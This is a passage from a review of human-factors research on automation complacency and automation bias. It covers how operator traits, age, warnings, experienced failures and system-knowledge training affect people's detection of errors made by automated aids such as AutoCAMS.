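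The idea is plausible, but the effect is suspiciously large. The reported *F* of 247.82 implies that the confidence split explained about 90 percent of the variation among participants left over after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Very little in psychology predicts performance that well, and these groups had performed alike a week earlier. The result should be replicated before anyone uses it to choose pilots.

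### Age and experience

If disposition predicts missed errors only weakly, facts an employer already has on file, such as age, might predict them better. In an experiment with an imperfect computer aid for managing medicines, Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) found that older adults relied on the aid more than younger adults did.

*The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) did not find the same difference. Leidheiser compared 46 undergraduates with 44 people aged 65 to 75. Participants had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a grid while also watching for a call sign. An automated table listed the distances between units, but it was wrong in 32 of the 160 trials. Leidheiser measured complacency by whether people did well when the table was right and badly when it was wrong, since they were then probably copying from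 it without checking. The two age groups did not differ significantly on this measure, and working memory did not predict it.

The design of the table did affect complacency. Both age groups were more complacent when the table listed the best three pairs, with the shortest at the top, than when it listed all nine possible pairs and left the participant to find the shortest distance.

With about 45 people in each group, Leidheiser had an 80 percent chance of detecting an age difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A large difference is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The two experiments also used different tasks, and an older person may well know more about managing medicines than about finding targets on a grid.

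*Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) examined trust in self-driving cars rather than detection of their errors. It found no overall effect of age on trust, although younger adults lowered their trust more after failures. Scores on the complacency scale did predict how much trust people reported, which is unsurprising because the 1993 scale closely resembles a measure of trust in machines. This result does not show whether high scorers would notice when the car made a mistake.

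Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers while they did a second task by hand. Students were no less likely to use the automation after it had failed. In a further experiment with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

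Riley measured reliance, and some of those pilots may have noticed the failures but decided that doing the sorting themselves wasn't worth the effort. Flying experience also differs from experience with a particular machine's errors. A pilot with thousands of hours may have seen very few failures, and each uneventful flight is another reason to expect none. More flight hours could therefore go with either better or worse monitoring.

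### How disposition, system and workload combine

A model in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains why a trait might matter and still predict missed errors so poorly. They define "complacency potential" as a tendency to be less attentive to a particular system. It depends partly on a person's lasting attitudes to technology, and partly on how reliable and consistent the system is and how much of the work it takes over. The questionnaires measure only the person's attitudes.

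This tendency becomes complacent behaviour chiefly when other tasks compete for attention or the operator is tired or poorly motivated. The operator then takes in too little information, either by looking at the gauges less often or by looking without registering what they show. This does no harm while the automation works, but when it fails, the operator may not know the true state of the system and so miss the failure or follow a wrong recommendation.

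Every time an operator leaves a reading unchecked and it turns out to be right, they learn that checking is unnecessary and pay even less attention. Noticing an error lowers their trust and brings their attention back. A missed error that causes no visible harm looks to the operator like another success, so it also reinforces the belief that checking is unnecessary.

Suppose two operators supervise the same controller, and one is readier to trust machines. On a quiet shift, both have time to check everything and detect errors at the same rate. On a busy shift, the more trusting operator skips a few checks, finds that nothing went wrong, and skips more the next day. After a month, the two may monitor very differently, although their questionnaire scores have not changed. If the more trusting operator then happens to catch a serious error, the difference may disappear.

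The model fits the main findings fairly well. It accounts for the near-perfect detection when people had only the gauges to watch, and for the poor monitoring by Prinzel's high scorers when the routine was constant. It also implies a low correlation when researchers average over many people and conditions.

Such a model is hard to test. If complacency potential fails to predict detection in an experiment, a defender can suggest that the workload was too light or the sessions too short. And to show that the trait matters under one condition but not another, researchers have to compare two correlations, which takes many more people than showing that a single correlation differs from zero. If the true correlation were 0.30 with constant automation and zero with variable automation, they would need about 167 people in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the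 NASA study had 40 people in all.

### Whether a missed failure shows complacency

All these experiments infer complacency from poor detection. The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to that inference in 2000. A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. In their view, a miss is evidence of complacency only if the person was monitoring less often than was optimal. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

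This matters in the 1993 task, where a pointer stays off centre for ten seconds. If participants glance at the gauges every 30 seconds and always notice a displaced pointer, they will catch a third of the faults, which is almost exactly what people with the constant routine did. To catch 82 percent, they would have to glance about every 12 seconds. But the more reliable routine misses only two faults in ten minutes, and every glance takes the eyes off the tracking task. Whether 30 seconds is too long therefore depends on how serious it is to miss a fault compared with a moment of bad tracking. Prinzel told participants in the self-efficacy experiment to focus equally on all three tasks, but that instruction doesn't specify how often to look at a gauge.

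One reply is that the participants' behaviour doesn't look optimal under any simple rule. The more faults a routine misses, the more useful it is to check it. The poor constant routine missed seven faults in every ten minutes, the alternating one 4.5 on average and the good constant one two. People who divided their attention sensibly should have watched the poor constant routine most closely, but they did badly with both constant routines and much better with the alternating one. Moray and Inagaki could answer that a routine whose reliability changes is worth checking more often, because the operator has to find out how well it is currently working. That could explain why people did well with the alternating routine, but not why they watched the poor constant one no better than the good one.

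Researchers can also record where people look. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes an experiment in which air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar display comparatively little. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention fairly evenly among the displays, even though the worst one erred six times as often as the best. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse under high workload. Dividing attention evenly is a poor strategy if people know how reliable each display is, but a reasonable one if they don't. Eye tracking also can't show whether people registered what they looked at.

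The most direct solution is to choose a task with a clear standard for checking. When an automated aid diagnoses a fault in a process, researchers can list the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis and count how many the participant opened. Parasuraman and Manzey cite experiments by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey that used this method. Moray and Inagaki's point about blame still applies, because a poorly designed display may cause people to skip some of the readings.

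The objection also applies to the trait studies, since people with high scores might miss more failures only because they prioritize their manual tasks. If so, they should have done better at those tasks, but in the NASA study they were also worse at tracking. A sensible trade-off is therefore unlikely to explain their poor monitoring, though their worse tracking also leaves less reason to call the poor monitoring complacency.

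## Training experiments: being warned of failures and experiencing them

An employer who cannot identify good monitors with a questionnaire can still try to train operators to monitor well. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that practice cures complacency and wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But the experiments tested very different kinds of training. Some trainees got extra practice, some were warned that the aid could fail, and some worked with an aid that did fail.

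### More practice

In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, Singh, Singh and Saha (2007) gave 80 non-pilots the three flight tasks from the 1993 experiments, with an automated routine monitoring the gauges. After ten minutes of manual practice, half trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60. In the following hour of testing, the 30-minute group detected 49.1 percent of the faults that the routine missed, and the 60-minute group detected 50.8 percent. The detection rate varied much more with the routine's consistency, from 59.1 percent when its reliability alternated to 40.9 percent when it was constant.

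The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the extra half hour of training from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so a large benefit is unlikely. The longer training did make people respond faster, but they may have become quicker with the keys without becoming more inclined to check the gauges. The instructions probably didn't help, because Singh and colleagues told participants to attend only to the tracking and fuel tasks, yet also to catch any fault that the automation missed.

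Other experiments from the same laboratory, at Banaras Hindu University, had similar results. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, report that 60 minutes of manual practice did not improve detection significantly more than 30 minutes did, and that performance feedback did not improve it either. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, again compared 30 and 60 minutes of automation training, with 120 non-pilots and three levels of reliability. They report more complacency under high, constant reliability and no benefit from longer training.

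A short, well-timed period of manual work may help more than a long one beforehand. The 2008 review describes an experiment in which Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993) interrupted a constant automated routine halfway through a session and had participants watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, participants detected more of its failures than before. This fits the finding that people monitor better when the automation keeps changing, though the manual period is as much a way of scheduling the work as of training the operator.

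### Instructions and briefings

Warning people about the danger costs less than giving them more time in a simulator. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research done with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes two experiments relevant to whether such warnings work. In both, students steered a simulated aircraft, reported when it passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid prompted them when a response was due.

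The first experiment, with 80 students, shows how many errors people make after an ordinary warning. Students with the aid were told that it was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Everyone with the aid got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning reduced their errors.

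Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text mistakenly states the opposite, that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlation suggests that suspicion helps, but the students gave their estimates at the end, and those who had caught more wrong directives had more reason to give a high estimate.

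Skitka then tried stronger instructions on 144 students in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must check, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

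Crews given the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, those ordered to check followed 3.31, and those briefed on automation bias followed 2.59. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Skitka concluded that explaining the errors reduces commission errors and that ordering people to verify does not, but the figures support only part of this. Skitka reports an *F* of 12.80 for the effect of training, but the published means and standard deviations, with 32 crews in each group, imply about 3.8. On those figures, the crews briefed on the errors did better than the crews with ordinary instructions by more than chance would explain. They made an average of 0.72 fewer errors than the crews ordered to check, a difference that could easily be chance.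 Since the briefing included the same order, the explanation may have added little to it. The briefed crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives.

A briefing may work better against commission errors than omission errors because a directive from the aid can remind operators of the briefing. When the aid misses something, no message appears, and operators have to remember to check on their own.

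### AutoCAMS

The gauges on Skitka's display were always visible, so the record of button presses couldn't show whether someone who followed a wrong directive had looked at them. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a task that hides the readings until the operator asks for them.

The task, AutoCAMS, simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five automatic subsystems keep conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within their target ranges until a component such as a valve or sensor breaks. A diagnostic aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, identifies the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator chooses a repair order from a menu and controls the damaged subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair fails. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and click on a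 symbol whenever it appears.

The operator has to click on a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of the last four minutes to see it. The reading appears for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. Confirming a diagnosis usually takes two to four readings, and the researchers calculate the share of these that the operator opened before accepting the diagnosis. Someone who opens three of the four necessary readings scores 0.75.

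That score measures how well people check the aid's diagnoses, and it largely meets Moray and Inagaki's objection. To measure how closely people watch while the aid is silent, the researchers count clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault.

### Training with false diagnoses and missed alarms

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used AutoCAMS in an experiment with 24 people to compare warning trainees about failures with exposing them to failures. All the trainees heard that the aid might fail, and some also encountered false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, those who had encountered false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning, but watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent.

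Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then ran the complementary experiment, with missed alarms in training. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and were warned that it could fail and told to cross-check it. Ten faults occurred during this training. The aid detected and diagnosed all ten correctly for the "information group" but missed two for the "experience group". The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so nobody in the experience group could overlook the misses.

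In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. During the quiet periods before the first nine faults, the experience group opened 19.1 readings a minute and the information group 14.4. At the first miss, 80 percent of the information group and 18.2 percent of the experience group made an omission error, meaning that they did not respond before a reading went beyond its outer limit.

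These percentages correspond to eight out of 10 people and two out of 11, which leaves two of the 23 participants uncounted. The difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but its size is very uncertain. The true error rate could be from about 49 to 94 percent for people who were only warned, and from about 5 to 48 percent for people who had experienced misses.

At the second miss, the error rates were 22.2 percent in the information group and 18.2 percent in the experience group. By then the information group had experienced a real miss, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the experience group had learned from two misses in training. The benefit of experiencing misses in training therefore came at the first failure. That benefit is still valuable in a control room, where the first silent failure could cause an accident.

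Experiencing misses did not lead participants to check diagnoses more thoroughly. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60 percent of the necessary readings. When the false diagnosis came, 74 percent of all participants followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group. The students who caught it had opened 89 percent of the necessary readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it.

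By itself, the equal number of commission errors is weak evidence that training with misses doesn't help. With 11 or 12 people in each group, the researchers had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a training effect that halved the error rate. Both groups had also just experienced two misses during the test, so their experience differed less than it had after training. That makes it more striking that 74 percent of participants still accepted the aid's next wrong answer.

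Bahner and colleagues explain this by what trust researchers call functional specificity, meaning that people form a separate view of each thing a system does. A missed alarm is evidence that the aid can fail to detect a fault, but it is little evidence about whether the aid correctly diagnoses the faults it does detect. People who learn not to rely on the absence of an alarm will look at the readings between alarms, but when an alarm comes they may feel relieved and accept its diagnosis without checking. Someone who has met only false diagnoses has learned to question what the aid reports, but has no new reason to worry when it reports nothing.

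Earlier research on warning systems makes a similar distinction. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means taking no precautions while the system indicates that all is well. Bahner and colleagues note that researchers still disagreed about whether the two are independent. They also cite Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust of one function can spread to others. If distrust does not spread, trainers have to stage a failure of each function, which Bahner and colleagues recommend. They add that separate levels of trust are desirable in themselves. An operator who stopped believing a sound diagnostic program because of a faulty alarm would lose a useful tool.

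A later experiment on a simulated process supports this view and adds a delay between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an automatic repair facility that, depending on the group, was fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, they worked for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with misses encountered a wrong diagnosis. Overall, errors due to automation bias were much more common when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Trust differed between the training groups at the start of the test, but those differences disappeared during the session.

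### One early failure

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested whether a single false diagnosis protects people against the next one, and whether a long run of correct diagnoses weakens that protection. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment in more detail, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

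The participants were 88 engineering students, who had about four hours of manual training and then had to pass a 45-minute test before taking part. The aid was more automated than before and carried out the whole repair itself once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. It made no errors during practice. All the students heard that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses.

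The researchers assigned the students at random to four groups of 22. For two groups, the very first diagnosis in the experimental session was false. For the other two, it was correct. Within each pair, one group then worked through five correct diagnoses and the other through 20 before a final false one. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that no one could guess when the session would end. They then counted how many people followed the final false diagnosis:

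| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An early failure cut commission errors by about three quarters. The researchers report *p* < 0.03. An exact test, which is more reliable with so few errors, gives *p* = 0.049. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points.

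Reichenbach and colleagues had expected more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, because each correct diagnosis should make checking seem less necessary. They found no significant difference. But the table gives little evidence that the protection from an early failure lasts. The early failure reduced errors from six to none after five correct diagnoses, and only from three to two after 20. These numbers are too small to show whether, or how much, the protection faded.

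The evidence on checking is better. In the long sessions, people who had experienced a failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for people who had not, and the gap did not shrink significantly over time. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, without reaching the level of the group that had seen no failure. Trust rose while checking stayed almost perfect, which is another reason to measure trust and reliance separately. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept a diagnosis, so the extra checking added little time.

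The early failure happened after the experimental session had begun, so it was not strictly part of the training. An instructor could stage the same failure on the last day of a course, but trainees who expect staged failures might treat it as just another exercise. An operator who meets a failure at work has better reason to think it could happen again.

### Three routes to a commission error

AutoCAMS records every reading that people open, so the researchers could examine how each of the 11 students came to accept the final false diagnosis. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

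Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings needed to expose the error, which makes them the clearest cases of complacency.

Four students had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The students kept checking but had stopped paying attention to the results, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

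The last student had opened all the readings, remembered them correctly, knew they contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway. This is discounting, a bias in how people weigh evidence they have taken in. The student could not give a clear reason for the decision.

The students answered these questions after they had accepted the diagnosis, so the four might instead have read the nitrogen flow correctly, discounted it, and then remembered it as agreeing with their decision. Poor memory in general is less likely, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis failed to recall the readings. Manzey and colleagues' other experiment also supports inattention as the explanation, because students who caught a false diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who followed it spent no extra time.

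Each route calls for a different remedy. Requiring operators to open every necessary reading could stop them from skipping checks, if the rule were enforced, but it would not help the four who had already opened everything. They needed a reason to expect that a reading might disagree with the aid, and a previous failure provides one. People who discount a reading may need to know which source to believe when two conflict. Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is, and the proportions vary between experiments. In the experiment with missed alarms, about four in five of those who followed the false diagnosis had checked incompletely.

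### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's statement is right if "prevented" means eliminated. Even the group that made no errors had only 22 people, who encountered an early failure and then five correct diagnoses, so its true error rate could be as high as 13 percent. The statement is wrong if it means that training makes no difference, because one early failure reduced commission errors and failures in training made people check more. Two years after the review, Manzey, with Reichenbach and Onnasch, suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

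The statement is better supported for instructions. Orders and prompts to verify did not clearly reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, and briefings on automation bias reduced only commission errors. In the Berlin experiments, everyone got a warning, including the people who did badly. These experiments show that experiencing failures adds something to a warning, but without an unwarned group they can't show what a warning achieves by itself.

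It is hard to predict how much an employer would gain from training, because training can help only a little if most operators already catch the error. The share of people who followed a false diagnosis varied widely across three experiments that used versions of the same task. It was about 21 percent in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, 74 percent in the experiment with missed alarms and 12.5 percent among the 88 students.

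Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge that they compressed into a few hours what takes months or years at work. Their participants met a failure after at most 20 correct diagnoses, while an operator may see thousands before one. Trainers can also stage only the failures they have thought of, so if protection really is specific to the kind of failure experienced, operators will be least prepared for the kinds nobody foresaw.

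### Error management training

Despite its name, "error management training" usually refers to something other than these methods. Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of error management*, define it as training in which learners explore a task actively and are explicitly encouraged to make errors and learn from them. A trainee learning AutoCAMS this way would get the controls and a few basic instructions, let the cabin pressure drop several times, and work out why. Trainees in the Berlin experiments instead had to notice errors made by the aid.

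Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants in total. The comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions designed to avoid errors or explored without any encouragement to make them. People who received error management training did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average, so a typical trainee outperformed about 67 percent of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.56 standard deviations when researchers measured performance after training rather than during it.

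These results show how well people learned a skill, not whether they would be better at catching a machine's errors. The method could plausibly help with correcting errors, since people who have already got a system into trouble have practised getting it out. A false diagnosis by an automated aid, however, is more like someone else's error than one's own. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research*, a 2025 article in *Review of Educational Research*, treats learning from these two kinds of error separately, and notes that no one had previously synthesised the evidence on learning from other people's errors.

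In aviation, the term covers training crews to manage their own errors in flight. Thomas interviewed 14 experienced instructors and training captains for *Error Management Training*, a report for the ATSB. They recommended hands-on practice with errors and the problems they cause. Thomas also observed an airline's two-day simulator programme. Instructors discussed general strategies for managing threats and errors in only 14.6 percent of exercises on the training day and 4.5 percent on the day of the proficiency check. More often they pointed out the traps in a particular exercise.

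Airlines could add silent misses and false diagnoses to such sessions without building anything new, because they already simulate engine failures and system malfunctions in training. Thomas did not test whether crews trained this way catch more errors, and called for further research to validate the skills the training is meant to develop.

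## Experiments on explaining and correcting an error

Most of the training described so far aims to make people look at the right readings. An operator who finds a reading that disagrees with the automation still has to work out why and correct the problem, which take different skills. People diagnose a fault by reasoning backwards from a symptom to its cause, and control a process by reasoning forwards from an action to its effect. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, note that people generally find reasoning backwards harder. They also cite work by Landeweerd (1979) in which people's ability at diagnosis was independent of their ability at control.

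Operators may know how a system works, what procedure to follow or how reliable the system is, and one kind of knowledge does not guarantee another. In the leaking valve example, someone could memorise the test for a leak without knowing where the flow meter is. An operator who knows only that the controller misses one leak in ten has reason to be suspicious, but that knowledge doesn't help them find the leak.

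### Learning how a device works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small control panel. All of them had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned how the panel supposedly controlled a "phaser bank" on the starship from *Star Trek*. Power flows through a booster to two accumulators, a selector connects one accumulator to the phasers, and a button fires them. One light shows that the booster is working and another that the main accumulator is, but the secondary accumulator has no light. This group had to answer every question on a test of the mechanism correctly before starting the procedures.

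Over three tests, the last a week later, people who knew the mechanism carried out a correct procedure 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the rote learners. They were also about 20 percent faster. Some malfunction procedures contained unnecessary steps, and after a week the people who knew the mechanism skipped them in 48 percent of the cases where they could, compared with 16 percent for the rote learners. Learning the mechanism took 19 minutes and saved about 13 minutes of later training. The published significance tests overstate the certainty of these differences because they treat 1,872 responses from 40 people as independent.

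The benefit of learning the mechanism varied a lot between malfunctions. When the secondary accumulator failed, the remedy was to switch to the main one. After a week, all 18 of the returning participants who had learned the mechanism did this, compared with 12 of the 19 rote learners. When the phasers themselves failed, the main accumulator's light was on, so the fault had to lie beyond it and trying the other accumulator was pointless. Only two of the 18 and four of the 19 handled this correctly. Most of the others tried the second accumulator anyway. Kieras and Bovair think that people had merged the malfunction procedures into a single rule of trying both accumulators before giving up. Those who had learned the mechanism had passed a test on the facts they needed, but most didn't put them together.

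They were also more likely than the rote learners to conclude wrongly that the device was broken without pressing the firing button. This mistake made up 28 percent of their errors and 5 percent of the rote learners' errors, or about 49 cases against 15. Reasoning about the mechanism can convince a person that pressing the button won't work, while a rote learner presses it because it is the next step.

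In a second experiment, participants had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. Those who knew the mechanism inferred the steps directly and took almost the minimum time. The others found similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets people infer what to do. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras adds that the device's overall function and the principles behind it are not important for making these inferences. For example, a driver who knows which fuse feeds which lamp can find a blown fuse without knowing Ohm's law.

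The phaser panel was a hand-operated device with broken parts, so its faults were not strictly automation errors. The reasoning is similar, though, because an operator who finds that a controller's report is wrong also has to work out which part could cause that symptom.

### Principles, procedures and rules of thumb

Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, found no such benefit. Participants ran PLANT, a simulated production process, and diagnosed familiar and unfamiliar failures. Everyone received minimal instructions. One group also received operating procedures, another received the principles of how the process behaves, and another received both. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. The instructions did not affect how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, though procedures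 did make control steadier. Morris's (1983) dissertation on the same experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, recommends using theory sparingly in training, writing good procedures and helping operators to use the knowledge they already have.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people on the Cabin Air Management System, a forerunner of the AutoCAMS task in the Berlin experiments. Some learned how the subsystems affect one another, and others learned precise procedures for each disturbance. The researchers expected procedures to work better for practised faults and system knowledge to work better for new ones. The training changed people's strategies and understanding of the system but had little effect on how well they controlled it. Seventeen of them returned eight months later without having practised,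 and the expected general decline did not appear. With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so it may have missed a moderate effect of the training.

Teaching people about the system worked better in a longer experiment. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, gave two groups six hours of training and then three hours of work, with loud noise in the middle hour. The group taught about the system controlled it better, especially when faults were unfamiliar or complex. The group taught procedures did better on lower-priority tasks and was less disturbed by the noise. A plausible reason is that working out a solution takes more attention than following steps. Hockey and colleagues recommend teaching both system knowledge and procedures.

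The earlier studies that Sauer, Hockey and Wastell review also have conflicting results. In two studies from the 1970s, people with procedural instruction did no worse than people who had learned principles, even on new faults. But in a 1988 experiment by Patrick and Haines, people who had heard a "technical story" about what the components do handled new faults better than people who had learned diagnostic rules. Most of these results fit Kieras's distinction, in that knowledge of particular components and their connections tends to help, while general principles tend not to. However, this interpretation was made after the fact, and none of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of knowledge on unfamiliar automation errors.

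The 2008 experiment by Sauer and colleagues is the clearest example of training that helped in one phase and did harm in another. Thirty-nine trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies spent about four hours learning procedures for the cabin system. Nineteen of them also learned six rules of thumb, three for diagnosis, such as a warning not to confuse one fault with another, and three for control, such as an instruction to act even when the situation is unfamiliar. A week later, with the rules displayed on cards, posters and a screen, all 39 worked through faults they had practised, new faults, and complex faults they could not repair.

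| | With rules of thumb | Procedures only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, practised faults | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Control failures, new faults | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Fatigue (0 to 100) | 53.6 | 36.7 |

The rules cut wrong diagnoses from 53.3 to 37.0 percent overall, though the true reduction could be from about 2 to 31 percentage points. The same people then controlled the new and complex faults worse. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the rules conflicted, because those for diagnosis encouraged reflection and those for control encouraged action. The rules may also have used up attention, which would fit the higher fatigue.

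The better diagnoses did not come from better understanding. On a test of how the system works, the group with the rules averaged 9.6 points out of 21 and the other group 10.4. The rules presumably helped people use what they knew more carefully.

Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010), in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, looked for a training method that would work for both phases. Forty technical students completed the study. One group practised each of five faults five times. A second practised each fault three times, focusing alternately on finding the fault and on keeping the system stable. A third did the same, but the instructor also froze the simulation and asked what was happening and what to do next. The researchers tested everyone the same day, and again after two and six weeks.

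No method was best overall. Drill helped people to diagnose the faults they had practised, while alternating emphasis combined with the frozen simulations helped with new faults. The evidence for this is stronger for the speed of diagnosis (*p* < 0.05) than for its accuracy (*p* < 0.10). The frozen simulations were supposed to work by improving awareness of the situation, but the three groups did about equally well on a separate test of awareness. So the method may have helped for some other reason, or the test may not have been sensitive enough.

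The best method might also depend on the trainee. *The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences* (Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues, 2011) examined whether mental ability, cognitive style and conscientiousness change how well drill and error training work. The researchers trained 38 people for five hours and tested them nine weeks later. That sample is small for such a question. If half received each method, the study would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if a trait correlated at about 0.75 with performance under one method and not at all under the other.

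### Having the knowledge and not using it

In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues show how an automated aid can stop people from using knowledge they have. All 56 engineering students learned to diagnose faults in AutoCAMS by hand and passed a test on the procedures. The researchers then assigned 14 to work without an aid and 42 to work with one of three aids. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a false one.

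Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly. Of the 42 with an aid, 18 followed its false diagnosis. The share who followed it was 43 percent with an aid that only gave a diagnosis, 50 percent with one that also listed what to do, and 36 percent with one that carried out the repair itself. These three rates do not differ significantly. The difference between having an aid and not having one is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

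The students had all received the same training before being assigned to groups at random, so knowledge of how to explain the fault should have been similar across the groups. Eleven of the 18 had even opened every reading they needed, but many may not have taken in what they saw. More lessons on how the system works would probably not have helped them much.

### Learning how reliable an aid is

Operators often learn an aid's reliability by watching it succeed and fail. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) modelled this process using data from 240 students in three earlier experiments. The students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct. In most conditions the aid's true reliability changed without notice,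 for example from 90 to 30 percent and back.

The simplest successful model is the delta rule, in which people adjust their estimate by a fraction of their last surprise:

*r*(new) = *r*(old) + *α* × (outcome − *r*(old))

Here *r* is the estimated reliability, the outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. If *α* is 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of 0.90 to 0.81. Each update shrinks the influence of earlier outcomes, so recent outcomes count most.

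A model with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, people keep a slow and a fast estimate of how often the aid is right. They normally use the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 0.31. Suppose someone with those values starts with both estimates at 0.90. After one error, the slow estimate is 0.87 and the fast one 0.59. The gap is below the threshold, so the person still believes the aid is right 87 percent of the time. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 0.85 and 0.38. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person believes the aid is right only 38 percent of the time.

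People therefore tend to ignore one error but react strongly to two in a row. This is sensible if the aid has just broken down, but harmful if the errors happened by chance. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time will get both decisions wrong in about one of every hundred pairs.

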